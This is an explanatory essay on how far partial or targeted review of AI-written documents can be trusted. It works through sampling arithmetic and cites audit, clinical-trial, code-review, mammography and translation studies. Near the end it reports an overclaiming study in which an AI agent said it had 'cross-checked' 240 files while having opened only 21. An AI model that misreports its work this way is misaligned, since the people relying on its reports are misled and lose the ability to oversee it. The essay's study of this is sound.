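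*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*).

With 40 claims, 2 errors and 5 checks, the chance of missing both errors is C(38, 5) / C(40, 5), or 501,942 divided by 658,008, which is 76%. Multiplying two probabilities gives the same answer more quickly. The reviewer leaves 35 of the 40 claims unchecked, so the first error is among them with probability 35/40. If it is, the second error is also unchecked with probability 34/39.

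The location of errors in the document affects the chance of missing them if the reviewer draws whole paragraphs at random, but not if they draw individual claims. Suppose the 40 claims fill eight paragraphs of five, and the reviewer checks one paragraph. If the two errors are in different paragraphs, the reviewer misses both 75% of the time. If they are in the same paragraph, that rises to 87.5%. Since errors in AI text often cluster, it is better to number the claims and draw from the numbers. Dodge and Romig suggest drawing numbered chips from a bowl, but a random number generator is easier.

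### Confidence after a pass

In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak use Bayes' rule to work out how far a reader should trust a document that has passed. They assume that a document is either free of errors, with probability *p*, or contains exactly *f* errors. An error-free document always passes, and a flawed one passes with probability *q*. The chance that a document which passed is error-free, which they call the predictive value of a pass, is

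*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If 2,000 documents have 40 claims each, and half the documents are error-free while the other half have two errors each, a reviewer who checks five random claims per document will pass all 1,000 error-free documents and about 763 of the flawed ones. A document that passes therefore has a 1,000/1,763, or 57%, chance of being error-free, only seven percentage points higher than the 50% chance before the check.

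The starting figure of one half is an assumption, and it affects the result more than the check does. A reader who starts at 90% ends at 92%, and one who starts at 20% ends at 25%. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of error rates in ChatGPT's answers, gives some idea of a realistic figure. In answers from the thinking version of GPT-5, which typically contained seven or eight claims, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of answers had at least one major wrong claim. If errors occurred independently at those rates, a 40-claim document would have a 16% chance of containing no errors, well below one half, and about a 77% chance of containing no major ones, well above it. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so newer models may have different error rates.

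A reviewer can learn about the unchecked claims from a clean check only if they are unsure how error-prone the document is. Suppose they knew that every claim had a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. After five clean checks in a 40-claim document, each of the other 35 claims would still have a 4% chance of being wrong. The probability that the whole document is error-free would rise from 20% to 24%, but only because five fewer claims could be wrong.

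### Longer documents with the same number of checks

If a document grows while the number of errors and the number of checks stay the same, each check is less likely to hit an error. With two errors, five checks and a starting confidence of 50%, the formulas give these results:

| Claims in the document | Share checked | Chance of missing both errors | Share of all documents that pass | Confidence after a pass |
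|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| 20 | 25% | 55% | 78% | 64% |
| 40 | 12.5% | 76% | 88% | 57% |
| 80 | 6.25% | 88% | 94% | 53% |

As documents get longer, more of them pass, but a pass means less. A manager who tracked only the pass rate would think quality was improving.

Bańka and Chudziak also tested this by simulation. They built artificial documents from FEVEROUS, a collection of statements that people have labelled by whether text and tables support them. For each setting, they created 1,000 error-free documents and 1,000 flawed ones, and ran 20 random audits on each. As the documents grew from 10 claims to 80, the share of flawed documents that passed rose from 0.220 to 0.880, almost exactly as the formula predicts. This match was almost guaranteed, because the simulation draws claims at random and reads the correct label for each. The experiment confirms the arithmetic,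 but it doesn't test whether real documents and reviewers behave this way.

The formula can also give the number of checks needed for a given level of confidence. To go from 50% to 80% confidence that a document is error-free, the reviewer must cut the chance of missing both errors to a quarter. That takes 5 checks in a 10-claim document and 40 in an 80-claim one. Reaching 90% takes 7 and 53 checks, respectively. With two errors, the reviewer has to check about half of any document to reach 80% and about two-thirds to reach 90%, so a 200-claim report would need 100 checks to reach 80%.

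The confidence a reviewer needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Bańka and Chudziak show that if accepting a good document brings a benefit *V* and accepting a bad one does harm *L*, acceptance is worthwhile only when confidence is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). If publishing a flawed summary does four times as much harm as publishing a sound one does good, the threshold is 80%. Five clean checks would then justify publishing the 10-claim document in the table but none of the others.

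The problem is much smaller when the number of errors grows with the document's length. If a fifth of the claims in every flawed document are wrong, five clean checks give 82% confidence that a 10-claim document has no errors, and 76% for an 80-claim document. A small sample is quite good at catching a bad document, but it does little to distinguish a nearly perfect one from a perfect one.

All these figures are calculated for a reviewer who samples at random and recognises every error they examine. Dodge and Romig assume the same of their inspectors, but real reviewers overlook some errors, so they learn less from a clean sample. The calculation also counts all errors as equally serious. It uses a starting confidence of 50% for every length, although a longer document is less likely to be free of errors, so the last column of the table is probably too high for long documents.

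### An upper limit on the error rate

Few long reports are entirely free of errors, so it is often more useful to ask how high the error rate could be. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 random claims from a long document and finds no errors. If the document's error rate is *r*, this happens with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>20</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

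1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> = 13.9%.

After 20 clean checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, a reviewer would get 20 clean checks less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 14%. That probability would also depend on what the reviewer believed about the rate before checking, as in Bayes' rule.

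Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. They warn against concluding from this that a treatment is harmless. For samples of more than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, in which the limit is 3 divided by the number of checks. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, since a careless search can also find none.

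| Random checks, all clean | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These limits barely depend on the document's length when the sample is a small part of it. After 60 clean checks, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5% whether the document has 1,000 claims or 10,000, although 5% of the longer one is 500 errors. The limit is a little lower when the sample is a larger part of the document. In the 200-claim report, the limit after 20 clean checks is 26 errors, or 13%.

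*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) includes a small sample of this kind. The researchers used a language model to help build a set of reference answers from clinical trial protocols. Human experts reviewed the 40 items on which the model was least confident and upheld its decision on 35. They also reviewed 24 random items from the rest and upheld all of them. The researchers estimate that their reference answers are about as accurate as ones made entirely by hand. They may be right, but 24 clean checks are compatible with an error rate of nearly 12% among the other items. The thyroid laboratory's 151 clean results are much stronger evidence, but they are still compatible with an error rate of 2%, or about 90 of the 4,540 results its system released.

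A reviewer who finds one error in 20 claims knows that the document has an error, but has not shown that its error rate is above 14%. The same limit applies to testing for disease. A guide to sample sizes in *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* explains that if every test is negative, vets can conclude that a disease is rarer than a chosen threshold, but one positive test doesn't let them conclude that it is more common than the threshold.

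### Why chosen passages give no estimate

In the 200-claim report, a reviewer checks the 40 claims in the chosen passages and finds 4 errors. The reviewer would have found the same 4 errors whether the other 160 claims contained none or 60. Applying the 10% error rate to the whole report would give 20 errors, when it actually has 8. The better a reviewer is at choosing risky passages, the more this calculation overestimates the total. A reviewer who chooses badly may find no errors in the passages and think the report is better than it is.

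The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its *AS 1105*, an auditor may test every item in an account, pick specific items or draw a sample. The auditor may pick items that are "suspicious, unusual, or particularly risk-prone", or that have a history of error, much as a reviewer picks passages in targeted review. The results from these items "cannot be projected to the entire population", so an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about the other items has to sample them.

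Vets sometimes draw conclusions about a whole population from targeted samples. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* describes the approach in Switzerland, where officials have to show each year that certain diseases are absent from the country's herds. Targeted sampling needs risk factors that researchers have already documented and measured, whereas a random sample can represent all herds without further assumptions.

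*Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* gives an example for a disease of deer. It assumes that 1% of animals are infected, that 8% of adults die from causes other than hunting or slaughter, and that these adults are five times as likely to be infected as the other animals. To have a 40% chance of detecting the disease, vets need 50 samples if a tenth come from this high-risk group, but only 17 if four-fifths do. That saving depends entirely on the fivefold risk. If the two groups were equally likely to be infected, 17 samples would give only a 15% chance of detecting the disease.

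The equivalent for a document is the ratio of the error density in the chosen passages to that in the remaining text. In the 200-claim report, this ratio is 4 by design. For a real report, the reviewer could estimate it from an error log of similar documents, if the log includes randomly chosen passages.

### Combining chosen and random claims

A reviewer can check the risky passages and still estimate the total number of errors, by adding a random sample of the rest. Suppose they check all 40 chosen claims and find 4 errors, then check a random 20 of the other 160 and find 1. Each of those 20 stands for 8 claims, because 160 divided by 20 is 8. The one error therefore counts as 8:

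| | Claims | Checked | Errors found | Claims each check stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen passages | 40 | 40 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Remaining text | 160 | 20 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Whole report | 200 | 60 | 5 | | 12 |

Dividing the 5 errors by the 60 checks would overestimate the error rate at 8.3%, or about 17 errors in the report, because the chosen passages make up two-thirds of the checks but only a fifth of the claims.

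Auditors follow the same procedure. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, they project the errors in a sample to the items it came from, then add the errors from any items they examined in full. In its example, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a set of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects them to $60,000. Researchers weight their results in a similar way when they sample some groups more heavily than others. In *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of what the makers of code-writing models disclose about their sources, people checked 230 of an AI model's assessments. The sample was uneven across types of document and scores, so the researchers weighted each assessment by the inverse of the share sampled from its group.

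The method that gave the estimate of 12 is right on average but very imprecise. The report in the example has 4 errors in the remaining text, so a random 20 of those 160 claims will contain no errors about 58% of the time and one about 34% of the time. The reviewer will therefore usually estimate a total of 4 or 12, and can never get the true figure of 8. The estimate can also be too low by a wider margin. If the remaining text had 30 errors, a sample of 20 would still contain no more than one about 7% of the time. The reviewer should report a range with the estimate, or check more of the remaining claims.

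Every claim in the remaining text must have a chance of being selected, including dull claims and those whose sources are hard to open. If the reviewer can't check a selected claim, they shouldn't replace it with an easier one. Under a sensible PCAOB rule, an auditor in this position first treats the item as wrong, and needs to look for another way to check it only if that error would change the conclusion.

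This estimate does not cover omissions. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones, and has to sample from records that would include them, such as later payments. A reviewer of AI-written minutes could likewise draw 20 decisions at random from the recording and look for each one in the minutes to estimate the share left out.

AI checkers can make these estimates more precise without replacing the human sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate every item and people rate a carefully designed subset, and gives a way to calculate how many ratings of each kind a study needs. Suppose an AI checker marks 14 of the 200 claims as wrong. A reviewer then checks a random 40, of which the AI marked 3, and finds 4 wrong. The AI's count was 1 too low for those 40 claims, which scales to 5 too low for all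 200, so the corrected estimate is 19. If the AI usually agrees with the reviewer, the corrected estimate varies less from sample to sample than one based on the reviewer's 40 checks alone. If it often disagrees, the corrected estimate is still right on average, but the AI's ratings add little precision.

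## Full reading compared with partial review

A fair comparison of full reading, random sampling and targeted review would use documents whose errors are already known and allow the same time for each method. Without equal time, the comparison would mostly show that longer reviews find more errors.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with AI-generated text. The nearest evidence comes from clinical trials, where researchers have compared complete checking of records with reduced or targeted checking, and from code review, where researchers have planted known errors. None of these studies meets all the conditions.

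Large clinical trials recruit patients at many hospitals and clinics, where staff copy data from medical records onto the trial's forms. Monitors from the organisation running the trial then visit these sites to compare the forms with the records, look for signed consent forms and check whether staff followed the trial's rules. This is similar to tracing a report's claims to their sources. Complete monitoring is more thorough than full reading, because the monitors check every entry against the record.

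### Complete and reduced checking of trial records

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes ADAMON, a study that compared two levels of checking in 11 academic trials. The researchers randomly assigned 104 sites to extensive monitoring, in which monitors checked all the data for every patient, and 109 to risk-adapted monitoring. At the risk-adapted sites, monitors generally still confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only a sample of at least 20% of patients, or at least 50% at sites with noticeable problems. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as long on site.

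Independent auditors, who did not know which kind of monitoring each site had received, later checked the files of 1,618 patients for uncorrected major breaches of the trial's rules. They found at least one for 64.2% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at the others. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods. Their confidence interval is consistent with extensive monitoring lowering the share of patients with such a breach by up to 8.2 percentage points.

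This result supports partial review of trials more than partial review of documents. Many of the breaches were things like a blood test that staff had skipped or done late. A monitor who finds such a breach can't undo it, so the patient's file still counts as flawed at the audit. But a reviewer who finds a wrong figure in a report can usually correct it, so checking the whole document should find more errors and leave fewer behind.

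The audits show this for one kind of problem that monitors could fix. Sites must report serious adverse events, such as an unplanned hospital stay. Among the events reported late or not at all, 18% were still unreported at the extensively monitored sites, compared with 31% at the others. An unreported event is an omission, which a monitor finds by reading the medical record.

Another trial measured what site visits add to cheaper checks. In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 99 sites of START, an HIV treatment trial, to annual visits and 97 to no visits. At all 196 sites, staff did their own checks twice a year and START's organisers checked the incoming data centrally.

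The main figure in START counts participants with detected problems, such as consent violations or late reports of illness, so a higher number suggests better detection. Problems were detected for 134 of 2,107 participants (6.4%) at sites with visits and 85 of 2,264 (3.8%) at sites without. If problems were equally common in both groups, only about 60% as many were detected at the sites without visits. The visits cost over $2 million, or roughly $37,000 for each additional participant with a known problem. Wyman Engen and colleagues judged the visits' value to the trial to be limited, given the nature of the extra problems.

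Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, which reviewed research up to March 2021, found only eight eligible studies of any monitoring method. In two large studies combined, major or critical findings were 1.03 times as likely under risk-based monitoring as under extensive monitoring, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.33. Cochrane has moderate confidence in this result and low or very low confidence in most of the others.

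One study in the review compared checking all the data with checking only selected data, which is close to targeted review. Compared with the complete check, targeted checking left errors in a further 1.47% of the data. Whether that is small depends on how many entries were wrong at the start. If 2% were wrong, the targeted check left almost three-quarters of the errors in place. The comparison also overstates the accuracy of the complete check, because it doesn't count errors that both methods missed.

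### Sites chosen by warning signs

The studies above show what happens when monitors check less, but not whether they checked the right places. Finding that out requires examining the places that targeted review would have skipped. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) did this in the TEMPER study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*.

Targeting is common in academic trials. Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues surveyed British trials units in November 2018 for *Monitoring in practice* (2020). Of the 37 units that answered, 36 used central checks to guide, target or supplement their visits to trial sites. A typical system has a list of warning signs, called triggers, such as a site returning fewer than 80% of its forms, answering data queries slowly or breaking the trial's protocol. Staff can also register a "general concern" about a site.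 Teams visit the sites with the most triggers first.

Stenning and colleagues followed three large cancer trials that already worked this way. Each time a team chose a site for a visit, a program proposed a second site that had a similar number of patients and had been in the trial for a similar time, but had as low a trigger score as possible. Monitors planned the same checks at both sites and usually visited them within four weeks of each other. They completed 42 pairs of visits between 2013 and 2016. The chosen sites had a much higher average trigger score than their matches (4.0 compared with 0.8).

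The main measure was the share of sites where the visit revealed at least one major or critical problem that the trial team did not already know about. A committee reviewed how serious the problems were without knowing which kind of site they came from. Based on earlier monitoring reports, the researchers expected to find such a problem at about 70% of triggered sites, and they planned the study to detect a difference if the rate at the other sites was 40%.

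| Sites with at least one new | Triggered | Untriggered | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical problem | 88% | 81% | 7 (−8 to 23) | 1.1 |
| Same, leaving out re-consent | 86% | 60% | 26 (8 to 44) | 1.4 |
| Same, leaving out all consent | 69% | 45% | 24 (3 to 44) | 1.5 |
| Critical problem | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) | 1.9 |

On the main measure, the triggers barely distinguished bad sites from ordinary ones. Four out of five untriggered sites, which nobody would normally have visited, had a serious problem. The site with the most problems, 33, was also untriggered.

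The result looks better once re-consent is left out. When new safety information arrives, staff may have to ask patients to sign another consent form, and many had not done so in good time. These lapses made up about half of all the findings. Before the researchers first analysed the results, the committee had recommended a separate analysis without these lapses, because most of the updates were minor and a letter to patients might have been enough. The same triggers therefore look nearly useless under one definition of a serious problem and moderately useful under another. The same difficulty arose with the medical scribes, because errors seemed to gather in different places depending on how strict the review was.

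Only three of the individual triggers showed even a modest link with problems at the visit: slow answers to data queries, protocol deviations and the staff's general concern. With so many comparisons, some of these links could be due to chance. Sites that returned their forms late or recruited the most patients were not clearly worse, although many trials use both as warning signs. The number of trial tasks the research nurse handled was a better clue, though no trigger covered it. Sites where the nurse handled more were less likely to have serious problems.

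These were all plausible signs, and experienced teams had chosen them. An organisation could run a similar test on transitions, summaries and exceptions with little effort. For each passage a reviewer selects as risky, a colleague would pick a safe-looking one of similar length from the same report. Someone who doesn't know which is which would then check both.

The last column of the table roughly suggests what such a test might find. In the 200-claim report, the chosen passages were 4 times as error-prone as the rest. If they were only 1.9 times as error-prone, the best ratio in TEMPER, they would contain about 32% of the errors instead of half. A reviewer who read only those passages would miss at least two-thirds of the errors. The comparison is loose because the table counts sites with at least one problem. When 81% of ordinary sites have one, the ratio can't exceed about 1.2. Triggered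 sites also had more problems each, with a median of three compared with one at ordinary sites.

TEMPER was small and covered three similar trials. Monitors knew which sites had set off triggers, and they checked more consent forms there. The main interval's upper end, 23 points, would still be a useful difference. Cochrane combined two studies of triggered visits and found a ratio of 1.83 in favour of those visits, but the interval ran from 0.51 to 6.55.

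Labelling a whole trial as high-risk may work no better. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, a retrospective review of 43 studies, found fewer problems in the high-risk ones, although monitors visited them more often. It attributes this to closer regulation, which leads researchers to plan such studies more carefully. The same could happen with a report if its writers had already taken the most care over the parts that everyone expects to go wrong.

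### How much a full reader misses

Monitors can only count the problems they find. Experiments with planted errors also show how many a reader misses.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to five files of code, each 44 to 63 lines long. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the developers. One defect gave customers at membership level 2 no discount, although the description just above the code specified 10%. The other, a missing "break" instruction, doubled the shipping charge for British orders. The developers did not know about the planted defects.

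| Developers who found it | File shown first | File shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both defects combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

Across both positions, the detection rate was 48%. Only 26 developers found both defects, and 30 found neither. The whole change was at most 315 lines long, well under the roughly 400 at which, according to Real Python, most people start to lose focus. Fregnan and colleagues also excluded anyone who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review, which probably raised the detection rate.

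The odds of detecting the missing discount were 64% lower in the last file than in the first, matching the fall from 61% to 36% in the table. For the missing "break", the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Developers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Declining attention or a wish to finish could explain this. More than 70% of the developers thought the position of each defect had made no difference to them, so a reviewer who feels alert at the end of a document may still be missing more there than at the start.

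The experiment covered only five files, and nobody seems to have measured how far detection falls over a sixty-page report. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) provides some evidence on longer reviews, from 330,343 pull requests in 182 projects. The odds that any given file received a comment fell by 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request. At that rate, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%. However, comments are only a rough sign of attention, and large pull requests may include many files that need none.

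In the same study, among files that developers changed again in the next pull request, the share with a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. The difference is small, and because the files were in alphabetical order, it could partly reflect what kinds of file come late in the alphabet. The large drop in the experiment may therefore overstate the effect of position in everyday reviews, where developers can return to a file and colleagues may read it too.

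AI reviewers also miss errors in text they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 checked 221 software files before release. It read about 100 of them in full, chosen because mistakes there could affect payments or permissions, and searched the rest for certain patterns. All four files with planted defects were among those it read in full, but it reported only two of the four defects.

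Claude Opus 5 at least told the user which files it had only searched. In another run, an agent said it had "cross-checked" 240 files of mathematical proofs, but it had opened only 21 and missed all three planted defects. Anyone who relies on an AI system for the full reading should ask for a log of the files it opened.

### Whether checking less makes each check better

If full readers miss half of the errors, a targeted reviewer has plenty of room to do better on less text. ADAMON tests this fairly directly because it randomly assigned sites to extensive or lighter, risk-adapted monitoring. Among patients whose data they checked in every area, monitors reported a problem for 62.0% under extensive monitoring and 64.1% under risk-adapted monitoring. If a lighter load had made monitors much more observant, the risk-adapted figure should have been clearly higher.

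Monitors who had less other work did no better at finding problems with consent forms. Both groups were generally supposed to check consent for every patient, so the main difference was how much else they had to check. Where monitors had reported no consent problem, the auditors found a problem in 7.0% of cases under extensive monitoring and 8.7% under risk-adapted monitoring, which gave monitors less to check.

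In the consent figures, monitors reported problems in 432 cases and auditors found 76 more, so the monitors caught about 85% of the cases that either group found. The true rate is lower if both groups missed some. Even so, 85% is far above the 48% in the code experiment, perhaps because a monitor with a consent form knows what to look for, such as a missing date or a signature on the wrong version. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but a specific question may help a reviewer more than a shorter text does.

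Developers in the code experiment who spent longer on the review were also no more likely to find either defect, after allowing for experience and other factors. However, they were not assigned different amounts of time, and slower reviewers may have found the code harder. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the bug-fix rate was lowest for pull requests with about ten files. Those with two or three files had rates above 60%, as high as those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change can leave a reviewer without enough context. Small changes may also be more common in code that already has bugs.

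The best evidence for reading less comes from AI reviewers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, gave models either a whole paper or only the page with the error. On 36 cases, the single page raised the share of errors found by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 for o3, but by only about 2 points, or less than one case, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may handle whole papers better.

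The test's design also favored partial reading. The researchers already knew which page to choose, and they left out errors that spanned several sections, which a reviewer with a single page could not have found. They also excluded equations and proofs, because these often depend on definitions elsewhere in the paper.

In the 200-claim report, someone who reads only the chosen passages needs twice a full reader's detection rate to find as many errors. If the full reader catches 48%, as the developers did, the targeted reviewer must catch 96%, a higher rate than any in these studies. Even in the first file, where the developers were presumably most alert, they found only 57% of the defects. A targeted reviewer could use the time saved to open the sources, which might raise the rate considerably, but none of these experiments tested this. An easier way to benefit from the higher detection rate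 early in a review is to read everything but start with the passages where an error would do the most harm.

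## Automation bias and errors outside the marked passages

Targeted review can backfire if marking some passages makes a reviewer miss errors in the others that they would otherwise have caught.

### Wrong marks and missing marks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes two forms of automation bias. Suppose a program marks 12 of a report's 200 claims as doubtful. The reviewer makes an error of commission by deleting a correct figure because the program marked it, and an error of omission by failing to correct a wrong date because the program left it unmarked. For targeted review, errors of omission are the main worry.

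Tired reviewers also miss errors, whether or not the document has marks. To separate the effect of tiredness from that of the marks, a researcher could give two groups the same document and the same time, show the marks to only one group, and count the errors each group finds in the unmarked text. If the group with marks finds fewer there, tiredness alone is unlikely to explain it. Those reviewers may have spent their time on the marked passages. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey likewise explained automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention.

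Some shift of attention is reasonable. In the 200-claim report, a claim in the chosen passages is four times as likely to be wrong as one elsewhere, so it deserves a harder look. Suppose the marked passages contain a share *m* of all errors. The marks raise the detection rate inside them by *g* and lower it outside by *l*. The reviewer then finds more errors overall only if

*m* × *g* > (1 − *m*) × *l*.

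If the marked passages contain half of the errors, the reviewer catches more errors overall only if the detection rate falls less outside the marks than it rises inside them. If they contain 90% of the errors, the rate outside can fall by almost nine times as much as the rate inside rises, and the reviewer will still catch more overall. A lapse in attention that does no overall harm when the marks cover most of the errors can therefore reduce the total caught when they cover fewer.

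### Marks on mammograms

Researchers studied this problem 25 years ago using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) asked seven radiologists to look for masses and clusters of tiny calcium deposits in 120 cases, 85 of which had an abnormality. The radiologists read the images without marks and under four conditions with marks, which covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and included an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

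The radiologists performed better with the most accurate marks than with none. As the marks became less accurate, the radiologists' performance fell, and they missed more of the abnormalities in unmarked areas. All seven showed the same trends. Missing marks and false marks both contributed, the false ones perhaps because the radiologists had to spend time dismissing them. The result for unmarked areas compares poor marks with better ones, so it doesn't show that accurate marks also do harm there.

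Later evidence also suggests that poor marks can do harm. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had read correctly without the software. It also cites a population-scale study in which accuracy was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That measure combines missed cancers with false alarms, so it doesn't show which got worse.

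In a study reported by HealthDay (2006), however, radiologists could still spot lesions that the software had not marked. The study's lead researcher, Stephen Taplin, concluded that radiologists must keep relying on their own judgement.

### Marked words in translations

The closest experiment to document review tested marks on machine translations. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were social media posts and abstracts of biomedical papers, with about 6,800 words in all. For each language, three translators worked without marks and three worked with each of these kinds:

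- marks from a model trained to find translation errors
- marks where the translation system itself was uncertain
- marks where at least two of three earlier translators had changed the text.

The researchers planted 13 serious errors, for example by removing a "not" or changing a number. The translators without marks fixed 44% of these, and those with marks fixed 60% to 63%, depending on the kind of mark.

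The results for each planted error show where the improvement came from. The table groups the errors by whether the trained model had marked them:

| Planted errors | Fixed without marks | Fixed with the trained model's marks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 marked in both languages | 61% | 78% |
| 4 marked in one language | 21% | 52% |
| 3 marked in neither | 39% | 36% |
| All 13 | 44% | 60% |

The translators with marks did better only on errors that the model had marked in at least one language. On the three it missed altogether, the two groups did about equally well. This is mildly reassuring, but three errors are very few, and the results for them varied widely. One was a piece of invented text. All six translators without marks corrected it, but only three of the six with marks did. Another was a wrong acronym, which one translator fixed without marks and two fixed with them. (The third was one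 of two wrong acronyms in the same sentence, which seem to share a combined figure.)

Sarti and colleagues also measured how much the translators changed inside and outside the marks. For comparison, they looked at how much the translators without marks had changed in the same places. These are the results for the trained model's marks:

| Share of characters changed | Inside, marks hidden | Inside, marks shown | Outside, marks hidden | Outside, marks shown |
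|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biomedical | 5% | 18% | 2% | 11% |
| Italian, social media | 23% | 38% | 6% | 18% |
| Dutch, biomedical | 21% | 20% | 9% | 6% |
| Dutch, social media | 36% | 30% | 17% | 8% |

The Dutch figures fit the worry about unmarked text. In social media posts, the translators who saw marks changed about half as much of the unmarked text as those who did not. They also changed slightly less of the marked text. The Italian translators who saw marks changed more of both. Sarti and colleagues suspect a cultural difference, but with three translators in each group, personal habits could also explain it.

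Changes don't always correct errors, so the researchers had other translators check a sample of the texts for remaining errors. In Dutch, an average of 30 major errors remained with the trained model's marks and 24 without marks. In Italian, the averages were 28 and 19, although the translators with marks had changed far more. With marks based on earlier translators' changes, the averages were 32 in Dutch and 6 in Italian. Better marks don't reliably produce a better text, at least in groups this small.

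The marks didn't save time consistently either. When Sarti and colleagues compared the same translators' work with and without marks, two-thirds took up to twice as long with marks on biomedical texts, while two-thirds were up to three times as fast with them on social media posts. The researchers suggest that checking a marked technical term is slow, whereas fixing a problem of style takes moments. Several translators called the marks distracting, and most thought the marks had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors.

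### Highlighted facts in AI answers

*HoT* (2025) studies a prompting method in which highlights mark key facts in the question and the parts of the AI's answer that rely on them. They don't mark possible errors. The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether AI answers to maths and reading questions were right. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

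| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

Students with highlights worked faster and were more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The paper estimates that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because most AI answers are right. Based on these figures, highlights improve accuracy when more than about 75% of answers are right.

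But a reviewer's job is to find errors, and overall accuracy can rise even as the reviewer misses more of them. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. Students with highlights would judge about 82 answers correctly, compared with 78 without, but they would also accept an average of 4.5 of the 10 wrong answers, compared with 2.8. If each accepted error has serious consequences, the highlights do more harm than good, even though they save a quarter of the time. These numbers are rough because the students varied a great deal.

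Many newer tools highlight the passages where a model seems uncertain. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents one such method, warns that a reader may reasonably assume someone has checked the rest. It recommends telling readers that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness, and avoiding any design that makes unmarked text look verified. The advice is sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether it changes how people read.

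Neither study separates errors inside the highlights from errors outside them. A test for document review would need to include planted errors of both kinds, as the translation experiment did, but many more of them.

### Wrong advice in medical trials

Medical trials have tested errors of commission much more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

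Doctors who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference across all six cases was 14 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference in those three cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

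Some of the difference comes from losing good advice, because everyone, including the comparison group, had ChatGPT. A better comparison would include people with no AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that had this baseline. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any.

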